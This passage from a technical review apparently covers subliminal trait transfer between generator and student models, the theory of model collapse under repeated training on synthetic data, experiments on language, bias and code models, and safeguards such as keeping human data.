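Using different models as generator and student does not fully prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of student models and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control student. When generator and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% did, with a median gain of 35 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points among those students. The 14% is far more than chance would produce, but the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to harm the Pythia students' general language ability.

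Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary dialogue than through numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which traits passed between different models when the requests covered a broad range of subjects, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies that found this with filtered prose. Prose can carry associations that many models share, such as a slightly warmer tone around one topic, which a keyword filter won't catch. Using a generator from a different family than the student removes patterns that only a closely related model can pick up, but it doesn't remove these shared associations. If the developer gave the generator a persona, training a second student on text from the same generator without the persona and comparing the two students would show how much of the persona was passed on.

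## The theory of repeated training on model output

The inheritance described so far happens in one step, from a generator to a student. If the student then writes training data for another model, it passes on both its inherited errors and its own. Over many rounds, these may build up into model collapse, a loss of quality or variety. Most of the theory deals with models far simpler than an 8B chat model, so the causes are easy to see, but the numbers don't transfer directly to a model of that kind.

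### Several meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight different definitions, which fall roughly into three groups:

- The model's error on real data rises, whether slightly, sharply or without limit.
- The distribution of its output changes shape. The model may lose variety or rare cases, or produce things that real data would never contain.
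- Extra training data brings less improvement than it would if all of it were real.

Researchers who define model collapse differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator repeatedly on a growing mixture of real and generated pictures. Its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, and they called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues disagreed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), because they use the term only for error that keeps growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

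For dialogue, loss of variety is probably the most relevant meaning. A chat model could lose most of its unusual replies and still score well on average.

### Refitting a normal distribution

Suppose that a single number describes each reply, such as its length, and that these numbers follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$. In each round, a new model learns the distribution from $n$ samples of the previous model's output. Maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes the samples most probable, estimates the variance as

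$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2 .$$

The estimate is slightly low on average because the sample mean $\bar x$ comes from the same samples and lies closer to them than the true mean does. The next model starts from this reduced variance and loses the same fraction again, so after $k$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2 .$$

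With $n=100$ and $k=100$, about 37% of the original variance remains. With 10,000 samples per round, 99% does.

The mean also drifts because each round adds a small random error to it. Its expected squared distance from the original mean is $\left(1-(1-1/n)^k\right)\sigma_0^2$, which equals the expected loss of variance. In the example with 100 samples, the last model produces a narrower range of replies around a mean that has shifted by chance.

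Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias in the variance estimate, but it doesn't prevent collapse. The expected variance stays constant only because a few chains of models with very high variance raise the average. With $n=k=100$, the median chain keeps about 36% of its variance. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that such simple models collapse with probability one, not just on average, unless the amount of data grows fast enough or later models keep the old data.

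### How rare replies disappear

Dialogue contains different kinds of reply, and some are rare. Suppose that one kind, such as admitting a mistake before correcting it, has a probability of 0.001. The chance that a sample of 1,000 replies contains none is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37 .$$

A student that copies the frequencies in its data would then never write such a reply, and neither would any model trained on that student's text. If the process repeats with 1,000 new samples each round, the chance that such replies have disappeared is 53% by the second round and 73% by the fifth. With 10,000 samples, the chance of losing them in the first round is about 0.005%.

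Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analyse a simplified language model that works like this. For each context, it counts how often each next token occurred. Let $V_k$ be the probability that two random draws from the model differ after $k$ rounds. Two draws go back to the same training sample with probability $1/n$, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two draws from the previous model, so

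$$V_k=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}V_0 .$$

Variety therefore shrinks by the same factor as the variance of the normal distribution. Eventually, only one outcome is left in each context, and an outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. So the reply with a probability of 0.001 has a 99.9% chance of disappearing.

Researchers disagree about how soon this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples, $n$, multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of its variety. For datasets the size of the web, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. The analysis by Seddik and colleagues suggests collapse could come sooner, because it counts only samples from the same context towards $n$. A set of 300,000 conversations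 might contain only a few replies to any particular kind of question. Real networks generalise from one context to another, so the effective $n$ is probably between that small number and the size of the whole dataset.

The counting model also exaggerates how permanent the loss of a reply is. Real networks rarely give a reply a probability of exactly zero, and a student trained by SFT starts from a base model that has learned from a huge amount of other text, so a reply missing from the dialogue data may still come back.

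Counting outputs by broad category may not reveal the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained small image models for six rounds on mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing, adding noise to the generated pictures between rounds. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level. By analogy, a chat model could apologise as often as before but lose the apologies that sound like a person's.

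### Sampling error, limited capacity and bias

These calculations include only the error that comes from having a finite number of samples, which shrinks with more data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also lists errors that arise because a model can't represent the true distribution or because training doesn't find the best fit. For example, if real replies are either very short or very long, a single normal distribution fitted to their lengths will produce mostly medium lengths, and collecting more samples won't fix this.

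The generator may also differ from people before the first round begins, or its settings may distort each round's output in the same direction. Sampling temperature is one such setting. For a normal distribution, sampling at temperature $T$ multiplies the variance by $T$. At a temperature of 0.9, ten rounds leave 35% of the variance, no matter how large the samples are. A hundred rounds of sampling error with $n=100$ would remove about as much. Magpie always takes the most likely token when generating answers, so a given question always gets the same reply, although the questions still vary.

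*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for diffusion models, which generate most AI images. It separates four sources of error and shows that one of them, truncation, is enough to cause a steady drift away from the real data.

Filtering can add another bias. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that selecting generated data by its similarity to a narrow reference set speeds up the loss of diversity, because the filter discards cases that are rare or absent in the reference. The paper's motivating examples are hospitals and banks that can't pool their data, but a reward model that consistently prefers one style of answer could have a similar effect on dialogue.

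### Replacing old data or adding to it

The calculations for the normal distribution and for rare replies assume that each model learns only from the output of the one before it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared this with keeping all earlier data, using linear regression, where they could calculate the error exactly:

1. The real data consist of $T$ examples with $d$ features each. A linear rule determines each label, apart from random noise with variance $\sigma^2$.
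2. The first model estimates the rule by least squares.
3. That model labels the same inputs again, with fresh noise. The next model learns from these labels alone ("replace") or from these and all earlier labels ("accumulate"), and the process repeats.

The expected error of the $k$-th model, measured against the true rule, is

$$E_k^{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,k,\qquad E_k^{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2}\;<\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6} .$$

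When each round's data replaces the previous data, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. When the data accumulates instead, the labels from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of it, so their noise moves the estimate by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total over any number of rounds therefore stays below $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times the squared error from the first round.

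Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the difference. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which each model learns only from the previous model's output but the amount of output grows every round. The table shows each error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data for each model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|
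| Latest generated labels, same amount each round | 10 | 100 |
| Latest generated labels, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Real labels and all generated labels so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

A larger dataset slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it. The error stays bounded only if later models also train on the earlier data, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that even when data accumulates, the final model is worse than one trained only on the real data. Ten times as many real examples would reduce the error to about a tenth of the first model's, whereas adding nine rounds of generated labels raises it to 1.55 times the first model's, about fifteen times the error from an equal amount of real data. This model has collapsed by the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*,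 but not by the one that Gerstgrasser and colleagues use.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. Developers with a fixed budget might train on a random sample of the accumulated data instead of all of it. Seddik and colleagues simulated this with their counting model, using only ten samples per round. After 500 rounds, only one of 100 chains had collapsed to a single outcome. When they sampled only from the few most recent models, collapse came later than with a single predecessor but still eventually happened. Keeping the oldest data therefore seems to matter more than mixing the output of several models.

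### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) also uses linear regression, but reaches the much more pessimistic conclusion that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. The main result concerns a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, where the synthetic labels follow a slightly different rule from the real ones.

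Let $p$ be the synthetic share of the data and $c^2$ the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. With a large dataset, least squares settles on a weighted average of the rules. The fitted rule is wrong by $p$ times the difference between them, so its squared error is $p^2c^2$. With $n$ examples in total, and in the simplest version of their model, the error is about

$$E\approx\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+p^2c^2 .$$

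More data reduces the first term but not the second, so the error levels off unless the synthetic share itself goes to zero.

How much this matters depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose $d=100$ and $\sigma^2=c^2=1$, so the error in the synthetic labels is as large as the noise in the real ones. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, the second term is 0.01. The sampling error falls to that level at 10,000 examples, and beyond that more data can at best halve the total error. If 1% are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, which only begins to matter at around a million examples.

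Synthetic data can also help when real data is scarce. With the same $d$ and $\sigma^2$, a model trained on 1,000 real examples has an error of about 0.11. According to the full formula, adding 1,000 synthetic examples with $c^2=0.1$ lowers the error to 0.08, while adding 1,000 with $c^2=1$ raises it to 0.32. The theorem applies when a developer has practically unlimited data, but developers rarely use a small generator for that reason.

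The two regression results don't contradict each other, because they rest on different assumptions and address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fit the generator to the real data, so its error is random and is smaller when the original dataset is larger. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the generated data differs from the real data by an amount that stays the same however much data there is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing without limit over more rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data eventually removes it. A pipeline could have both an error that keeps growing and one that more data can't remove, or neither.

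In a simplified model of neural networks, Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor synthetic data generally harms larger students more. The theory predicts that this can reverse once a student has more parameters than training examples. An 8B student has far more parameters than any dialogue set has conversations, but the simplified model differs too much from a pre-trained network for us to know which case applies.

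### How much human data is enough

Several teams have tried to calculate how much human data would prevent collapse. Seddik and colleagues bound how far a chain can drift from its first model when every round includes the original data. The bound keeps drift below a chosen level only if the amount of generated data grows no faster than the logarithm of the amount of human data. But their exact formula for variety shows almost no loss when the human dataset is large, even with much more generated data. The strict limit applies to drift and may partly result from how they proved it.

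Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, consider models that receive new human data in every round. Let $\theta$ be the list of probabilities that the current model assigns to the possible outcomes, $\theta_0$ the human probabilities, and $\mu$ the number of human examples added for each generated one. Over time, the model follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\tau(\theta)-\theta+\mu(\theta_0-\theta)+\varepsilon ,$$

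where $\tau(\theta)$ gives the probabilities after the temperature setting and $\varepsilon$ is the training error. Generated text pulls the model towards $\tau(\theta)$, and human text pulls it towards $\theta_0$. The theorem gives a value of $\mu$ above which the model is sure to end up near a stable mixture of the two.

If the rarest outcome has a human probability of 0.001, the condition at a temperature of 1 requires more than two million human examples for each generated one. Yet at that temperature $\tau(\theta)=\theta$, so the first two terms cancel, and without training error any positive $\mu$ brings the model to the human distribution. Marchi and colleagues describe their result as the minimum amount of human data, but they prove only that this amount is enough. At lower temperatures, generated text favours common outcomes and the model needs human data to counteract this, but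 nobody has calculated how much it needs for realistic text.

Zhang and colleagues measured the risk that repeated training fails. Each of their models trained on 128 examples, and they counted a chain as failed if the typical core of a category had lost more than half its share after six rounds. In one test with clothing images, keeping the failure risk at 20% required somewhere between 72 and 112 real examples out of 128. Those figures come from tiny datasets with deliberately added noise, so they aren't a suitable target for dialogue. The method may be more useful, because it predicts the six-round risk from separate single-round experiments. For nine of ten models on a simple two-dimensional task, its predictions were off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose errors changed from round to round, they were off by 16.4 points.

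### One round from a fixed generator

Most developers who use Llama 3 8B Instruct generate one dataset and train one student, so sampling error is a minor concern. A single round with 100 samples reduces the variance by 1%, and with 300,000 the loss is negligible, although the dataset can still lack rare replies to uncommon questions. Proofs about many rounds of training have little relevance to this case.

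The analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues is more relevant because it covers one round of training on data from a source with a fixed bias. If all the dialogue comes from the generator, $p=1$ and the remaining error is $c^2$, so the student ends up as far from the target as the generator is. If half the data is human, the remaining error falls to $c^2/4$. This assumes that the student averages its two sources, as linear regression does. A language model might instead learn to distinguish the sources and write like the generator in some contexts and like a person in others.

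The size of $c^2$ also depends on what the developer wants the student to imitate. A well-chosen generator may already be close to the good assistant that assistant turns should imitate. User turns should imitate human writing, but Llama 3 8B Instruct's output is very different from how people write. If human text is limited, the theory favours using that text for user turns.

None of these theories models a student that starts from an extensively pre-trained base model, as is usual. The SFT data may come entirely from a generator, which resembles replacement, but the student's parameters still contain much of what it learned from human text. One round of training is therefore probably safer than the formulas imply.

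### Counting rounds when the generator learned from model output

A developer's first round of training on model output may not be the first in the chain. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned partly from synthetic examples, so a student that learns from its conversations is at least two steps away from the people who wrote the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise used TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, as the real data in their language experiments. Their results show whether later models drift from TinyStories, but not how far TinyStories already was from human writing.

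A single count is also too crude when training data is mixed. One alternative is to give human text a depth of 0 and a model's output a depth of 1 plus the average depth of its training text. A generator trained half on human text and half on text of depth 1 then produces text of depth 1.5. If every new model takes a share $p$ of its data from its predecessor and the rest from people, the depth approaches

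$$D=\frac{1}{1-p},$$

which is 2 for a share of 50% and 10 for a share of 90%. It grows without limit only if no human text enters at all. This fits the other results, in which the regular supply of human data matters more than the number of models in the chain.

Depth can differ between behaviours. Nearly all of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training, much of it on human text, whereas its manner as an assistant comes mostly from post-training, which may be largely synthetic. Depth for dialogue style should therefore be counted from the post-training data, but developers seldom publish enough detail to do so. A developer who needs more conversations can at least avoid adding another round by using the original generator instead of the newest student.

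## Experiments with repeated training on model output

To test the theory on language models, researchers have each model write the training text for the next one, and repeat this for several rounds. The models in the main experiments are fairly small, with 9 million to 7 billion parameters. The experiments with several rounds used encyclopaedia articles, children's stories, biographies, general prose and computer programs, but none used dialogue. One study trained Llama 3 8B on its own replies to users, but only for a single round.

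### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, Meta's 125-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They continued to the ninth generation and repeated the whole experiment five times.

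The model's perplexity on real articles was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the originals. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. This was clearly worse, but even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text far better than the model did before any fine-tuning. When every round also included a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly. That version also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the human text may not be the only reason for the smaller decline.

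Passages to which the first model would have assigned a high probability became more common in the generated text, but so did passages that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Shumailov and colleagues penalised the models for repeating themselves, to check whether this kind of repetition was causing the decline. Perplexity doubled, because the models avoided repetition by choosing worse continuations. The team didn't test whether the decline came from beam search, the method they used to generate the text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, which narrows the text in every round, as a low temperature does in the theory. Ordinary random sampling might therefore have led to a slower decline.

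### Keeping the earlier text

Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that generated text is usually added to the existing text on the web rather than replacing it. They compared the two cases using a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12 to 125 million, all trained from scratch on TinyStories. Each model generated a dataset as large as the original, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it.

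With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose for every model size. By the eighth round, the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed level or fell, although only a fifth of the training text was original by the fifth model.

When the team replaced the old data with a growing amount of generated text, performance still fell, but more slowly, as the regression analysis predicts. Replacement did more harm at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

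However, average error can hide a loss of variety. In a parallel experiment with models that generate faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the later faces seemed to have lost details such as glasses.

The longest of these experiments, by Briesch and colleagues, also supports accumulating data. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) reports that they compared four ways of combining old and new data, and that only a dataset that kept growing preserved variety over the long run, for up to 50 generations.

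### Gender bias in generated biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether repeated training makes a model more biased. They first trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote biographies for up to five further rounds of training.

The team generated the text by having the model either continue the first 30 tokens of a real biography or write a new biography after reading three real ones. They also varied whether each training round started from the previous round's model or from the same fixed model.

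To measure bias, they gave the model real biographies and had it choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as attorney and paralegal. For each profession $c$, they subtracted its accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. The overall gap combines the 28 differences, in percentage points:

$$\mathrm{Gap}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c=1}^{28}\left(\mathrm{Acc}_{c,\text{men}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2}$$

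Squaring the differences stops a bias against men in one profession from cancelling a bias against women in another. After the initial training on human text, the gap was 13.2 points and the model scored 42.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows the gap after each further round.

| Training text and starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | MMLU after round 4 |
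|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies, previous model | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |
| Continued openings, previous model | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 33.8% |
| Written from examples, previous model | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 26.9% |
| Continued openings, fixed model | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.3% |
| Written from examples, fixed model | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 39.4% |

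In the first round, bias grew in all four synthetic conditions but fell slightly with human text, so the likely cause is the generated text rather than the extra training. The evidence that bias keeps growing in later rounds is weaker. In the condition with continued openings and a fixed starting model, the gap was almost the same after round 5 as after round 1. The gap also moved by three or four points between neighbouring rounds, and the published results include no margins of error.

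In the third condition, bias rose and then shrank almost to its original level. By round 5, however, the model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, and the model identified professions less accurately. The drop in bias wasn't an improvement, because a model can treat men and women more equally by becoming unable to judge either.

Some individual changes were large. After five rounds in the second condition, the model recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female ones, up from 20.5 points. For nurses, the difference in favour of women grew from 9 to 43 points. Other tests of bias gave mixed results. In the same condition, SoFA, a score for gender stereotypes, doubled, whereas the share of stereotyped sentences the model preferred in CrowS-Pairs rose at first and ended slightly below its starting value.

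Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, because the gap widened while MMLU hardly moved. Perplexity also improved as bias grew, but this is less informative because they measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text is easier to predict. The MMLU loss in the second condition had little to do with synthetic data, since repeated training on the same human biographies in the control lowered the score almost as much.

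In earlier experiments with Llama 2 and Mixtral, one round of training could either increase or reduce social bias. The results from the biographies are more consistent, but they cover only one small model, one kind of text and mainly one kind of bias.

### Which features of language disappear first

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compare repeated training with experiments in which people learn an invented language from one another in a chain. In those experiments, irregular features tend to disappear because they are harder to learn. To test whether language models also lose irregular features, the team ran Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original base model on them to produce the next generation. They repeated each condition five times.

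With Llama 2 and no filtering, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on the context or the speaker's purpose, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Ann who called", disappeared first. They survived for an average of 4.2 generations, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%, and by the third generation regular forms such as "wringed" had replaced rare irregular ones such as "wrung".

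Dialogue may be more exposed to this loss than encyclopaedia text, because people often use such constructions in conversation to emphasise or challenge something. No one has checked whether a chat model loses them in the same order.

Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped after three generations might think the model's language had improved.

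Filtering helped only when it selected for quality. A larger model, Llama 2 13B, scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. Training on the best 70% of passages kept the score at 0.48 after ten generations, while training on a random 70% left it at 0.33. A check with an evaluator from another model family supported the result.

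Ordinary human text scored 0.43, so the filtered text wasn't necessarily more like human writing. The filter slowed the loss of irregular verb forms, but they still declined by 15%.

The Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply word frequencies drop from common to rare words, fell from 1.07 to 0.82. This result is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues treat it as a sign of narrowing, but a lower exponent normally means that frequencies are more even.

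### Code models that check their own work

Code offers a clearer standard of quality than prose because a program either works or doesn't. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code models for five rounds, each on 5,000 programs that the previous round's model had written. They compared three ways of choosing those programs:

- With no review, every program entered the training data.
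- With external checks, a program had to compile, or in another version had to meet fixed limits on length and repetition.
- With self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter that it found most predictable, or the quarter that it rated most highly.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks, in that order. For external checks and for self-review, it shows the version with the higher final score on HumanEval+.

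| Model | Before training | No review | External checks | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model finished well below its starting point, whatever the review method. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, but their results don't show that such checks are enough, or even that they are better. Self-review gave the best HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and training without review gave the best MBPP+ score for two.

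The external checks were also weak. With Qwen2.5-Coder, requiring programs to compile raised the share of runnable training programs from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. A test of correctness would be a much stronger filter. Self-review was also more selective, discarding three-quarters of the programs, while the compile check discarded about 10% in the last round.

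The argument against self-review is stronger in theory. Let $p(c\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$ for task $x$, and $r(x,c)$ the chance that the reviewer accepts it. The accepted programs then have the distribution

$$q(c\mid x)=\frac{p(c\mid x)\,r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid x)\,r(x,c')} .$$

If the reviewer is equally willing to accept everything the model is likely to write, $r$ cancels out and $q=p$, so the review has no effect. Song and colleagues saw signs of this when a model's ratings of its own programs rose while their correctness fell. A dialogue pipeline has the same weakness if the same model writes the replies and selects which are good enough.

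The main comparison doesn't include models retrained for as long on human code. Since repeated training on human biographies also reduced a model's general ability, some of the decline in the code models may come from the training procedure itself.

### Repeated farewells from Llama 3 8B

The closest experiment to ordinary synthetic dialogue is by Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, who applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3 8B. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 to make a model less harmful with few human labels, by having the model criticise and revise its own replies according to written principles. Zhang's version had four steps:

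1. Zhang first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a general instruction dataset so that it could hold a conversation.
2. The model answered harmful questions, criticised each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. Zhang trained the model by SFT on 10,000 questions paired with the final rewrites.
3. The resulting model answered such questions twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer.
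4. Zhang used 5,000 of these pairs for DPO.

The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of this loss was in the second turn, where the score fell by 1.00, compared with 0.22 in the first. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data paired one question with one reply, so it had no examples of follow-ups. Any fault in the first reply also remains in the conversation when the model writes the second.

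Some replies ended with the same polite farewell over and over, such as "Have a great day! :)". Zhang called this model collapse and attributed it to the rewrites used for SFT, many of which contained repeated emojis. Zhang's explanation was that the model learned to repeat things at the end of a reply, first emojis and then whole sentences.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because Zhang didn't train another model on cleaned rewrites. The study also compares only the starting chat model with the final one, so DPO may have contributed to the fault.

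### Why this isn't collapse in the theoretical sense

Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which successive generations of models first lose rare outcomes and eventually produce data that barely resembles the original. In their theory, this can happen even if every training example is a clean sample from the previous model, because each finite sample misses some of what that model could produce.

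The training data in Zhang's experiment had a visible defect, strings of emojis, which the model apparently copied. Human-written replies with the same defect would probably have taught it the same habit. Cleaning one dataset might fix this problem, but it wouldn't bring back rare replies that earlier models had stopped writing. To demonstrate collapse, Zhang would have needed a chain of models whose output became steadily less varied or less accurate.

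The two problems can still be connected. If the model with the repeated farewells wrote the next training set, its successor would be trained on many more of them. A defect that is easy to remove in the first round could then become common in the text.

Zhang also concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability, one that appears only in sufficiently large models. The experiment can't show this because it tested only one size. Zhang compares the result with Anthropic's original model of about 52 billion parameters, but Anthropic used a different model and a different reinforcement learning method. A fair test would run the same procedure on several sizes of one model family, with equally clean data.

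There is also evidence from the Magpie experiments that an 8B model's text can produce a better model of the same size. A student preference-tuned on answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct scored about twice as high on AlpacaEval as the model that generated them. The gain depended on a separate reward model's rankings, but it is still hard to argue that an 8B model is too small to write useful training data.

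### Narrowing within a conversation

Dialogue can also lose variety without any training. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that when models talk to one another, their messages become more similar in meaning and less common tokens drop out. A classifier could still identify which model had written each message, so the models kept their own styles.

This matters for pipelines in which two copies of a model write a long conversation, because the later turns may be less varied than the earlier ones even before a student model is trained on them. Maiya and colleagues found their self-conversations more varied than a model's reflections on itself, but the conversations lasted only ten turns. Nobody in these studies trained a chain of models on such conversations to see whether the loss of variety within a conversation adds to the loss from repeated training.

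### Safeguards

Keeping human text in the training data is the safeguard with the best experimental support, but it doesn't prevent every problem. When Proskurina and colleagues began generated texts with the first 30 tokens of real biographies, gender bias still grew, even though human words made up nearly half of the training text. By analogy, starting each generated conversation with a real user's message may make the topics more realistic without correcting a bias in the replies. Complete human conversations would give the student model human-written replies too.

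Keeping the original data also means a collapsed model can be repaired. Gambetta and colleagues cite work by Bohacek and Farid in which fine-tuning only on human-made images reversed collapse in an image generator, but Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible. Both could be right, since a chain of models can't recover lost information from its own output but may relearn it from outside data.

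Some methods don't require knowing who wrote each text. Gambetta and colleagues mixed human and generated documents and trained only on those with the highest perplexity under the current model. Across three datasets and several model families, this worked about as well as training on human text alone, and sometimes better. Training on the lowest-perplexity documents made collapse worse. This may help explain why self-review helped Code Llama so little, since the better of the two versions of self-review kept the most predictable programs.

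A reply with high perplexity may be original or garbled, though, and a filter for dialogue would have to tell these apart. Combining perplexity with a check like the one Guo and colleagues used might work, but these studies didn't test the combination.

There is less evidence about simple cleaning. Zhang recommends removing repeated emojis and irrelevant text, possibly with another model, but leaves this for later work. None of these experiments isolated the effect of removing duplicate documents. Song and colleagues rejected programs with too much repetition, and with StarCoder2 this produced lower scores than no review. When Shumailov and colleagues discouraged repetition during generation, the results got worse. Removing a defect after generation seems safer than forcing the model to avoid it, and takes little effort, but it can't add missing variety.

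Detecting synthetic text is useful mainly when a developer has collected text of uncertain origin. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole collection by three properties: the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much three small models disagree about its predictability. If $f$ is the list of three values for a collection, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and covariance of those values in known human text, the score is

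$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)} .$$

A high score means the collection is unlike the human reference, after allowing for how much each property normally varies. In small tests, the score ranked collections by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from an unfamiliar family of generators. But a simple threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended until the team corrected it.

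Myakala and colleagues then fine-tuned models on contaminated text and found no loss of accuracy due to the contamination, so they couldn't show that removing it helps. Removing more text than was synthetic risked harming the model. They also used text from a single generation, so their results are weak evidence about several rounds of training.

A developer who generates dialogue already knows which turns the generator wrote, so detecting synthetic text is more useful for checking the supposedly human data. Crowdworkers may use language models too. But if a detector misclassifies plain or repetitive human messages as synthetic, filtering them out will remove some of the variety that the human text was supposed to provide.
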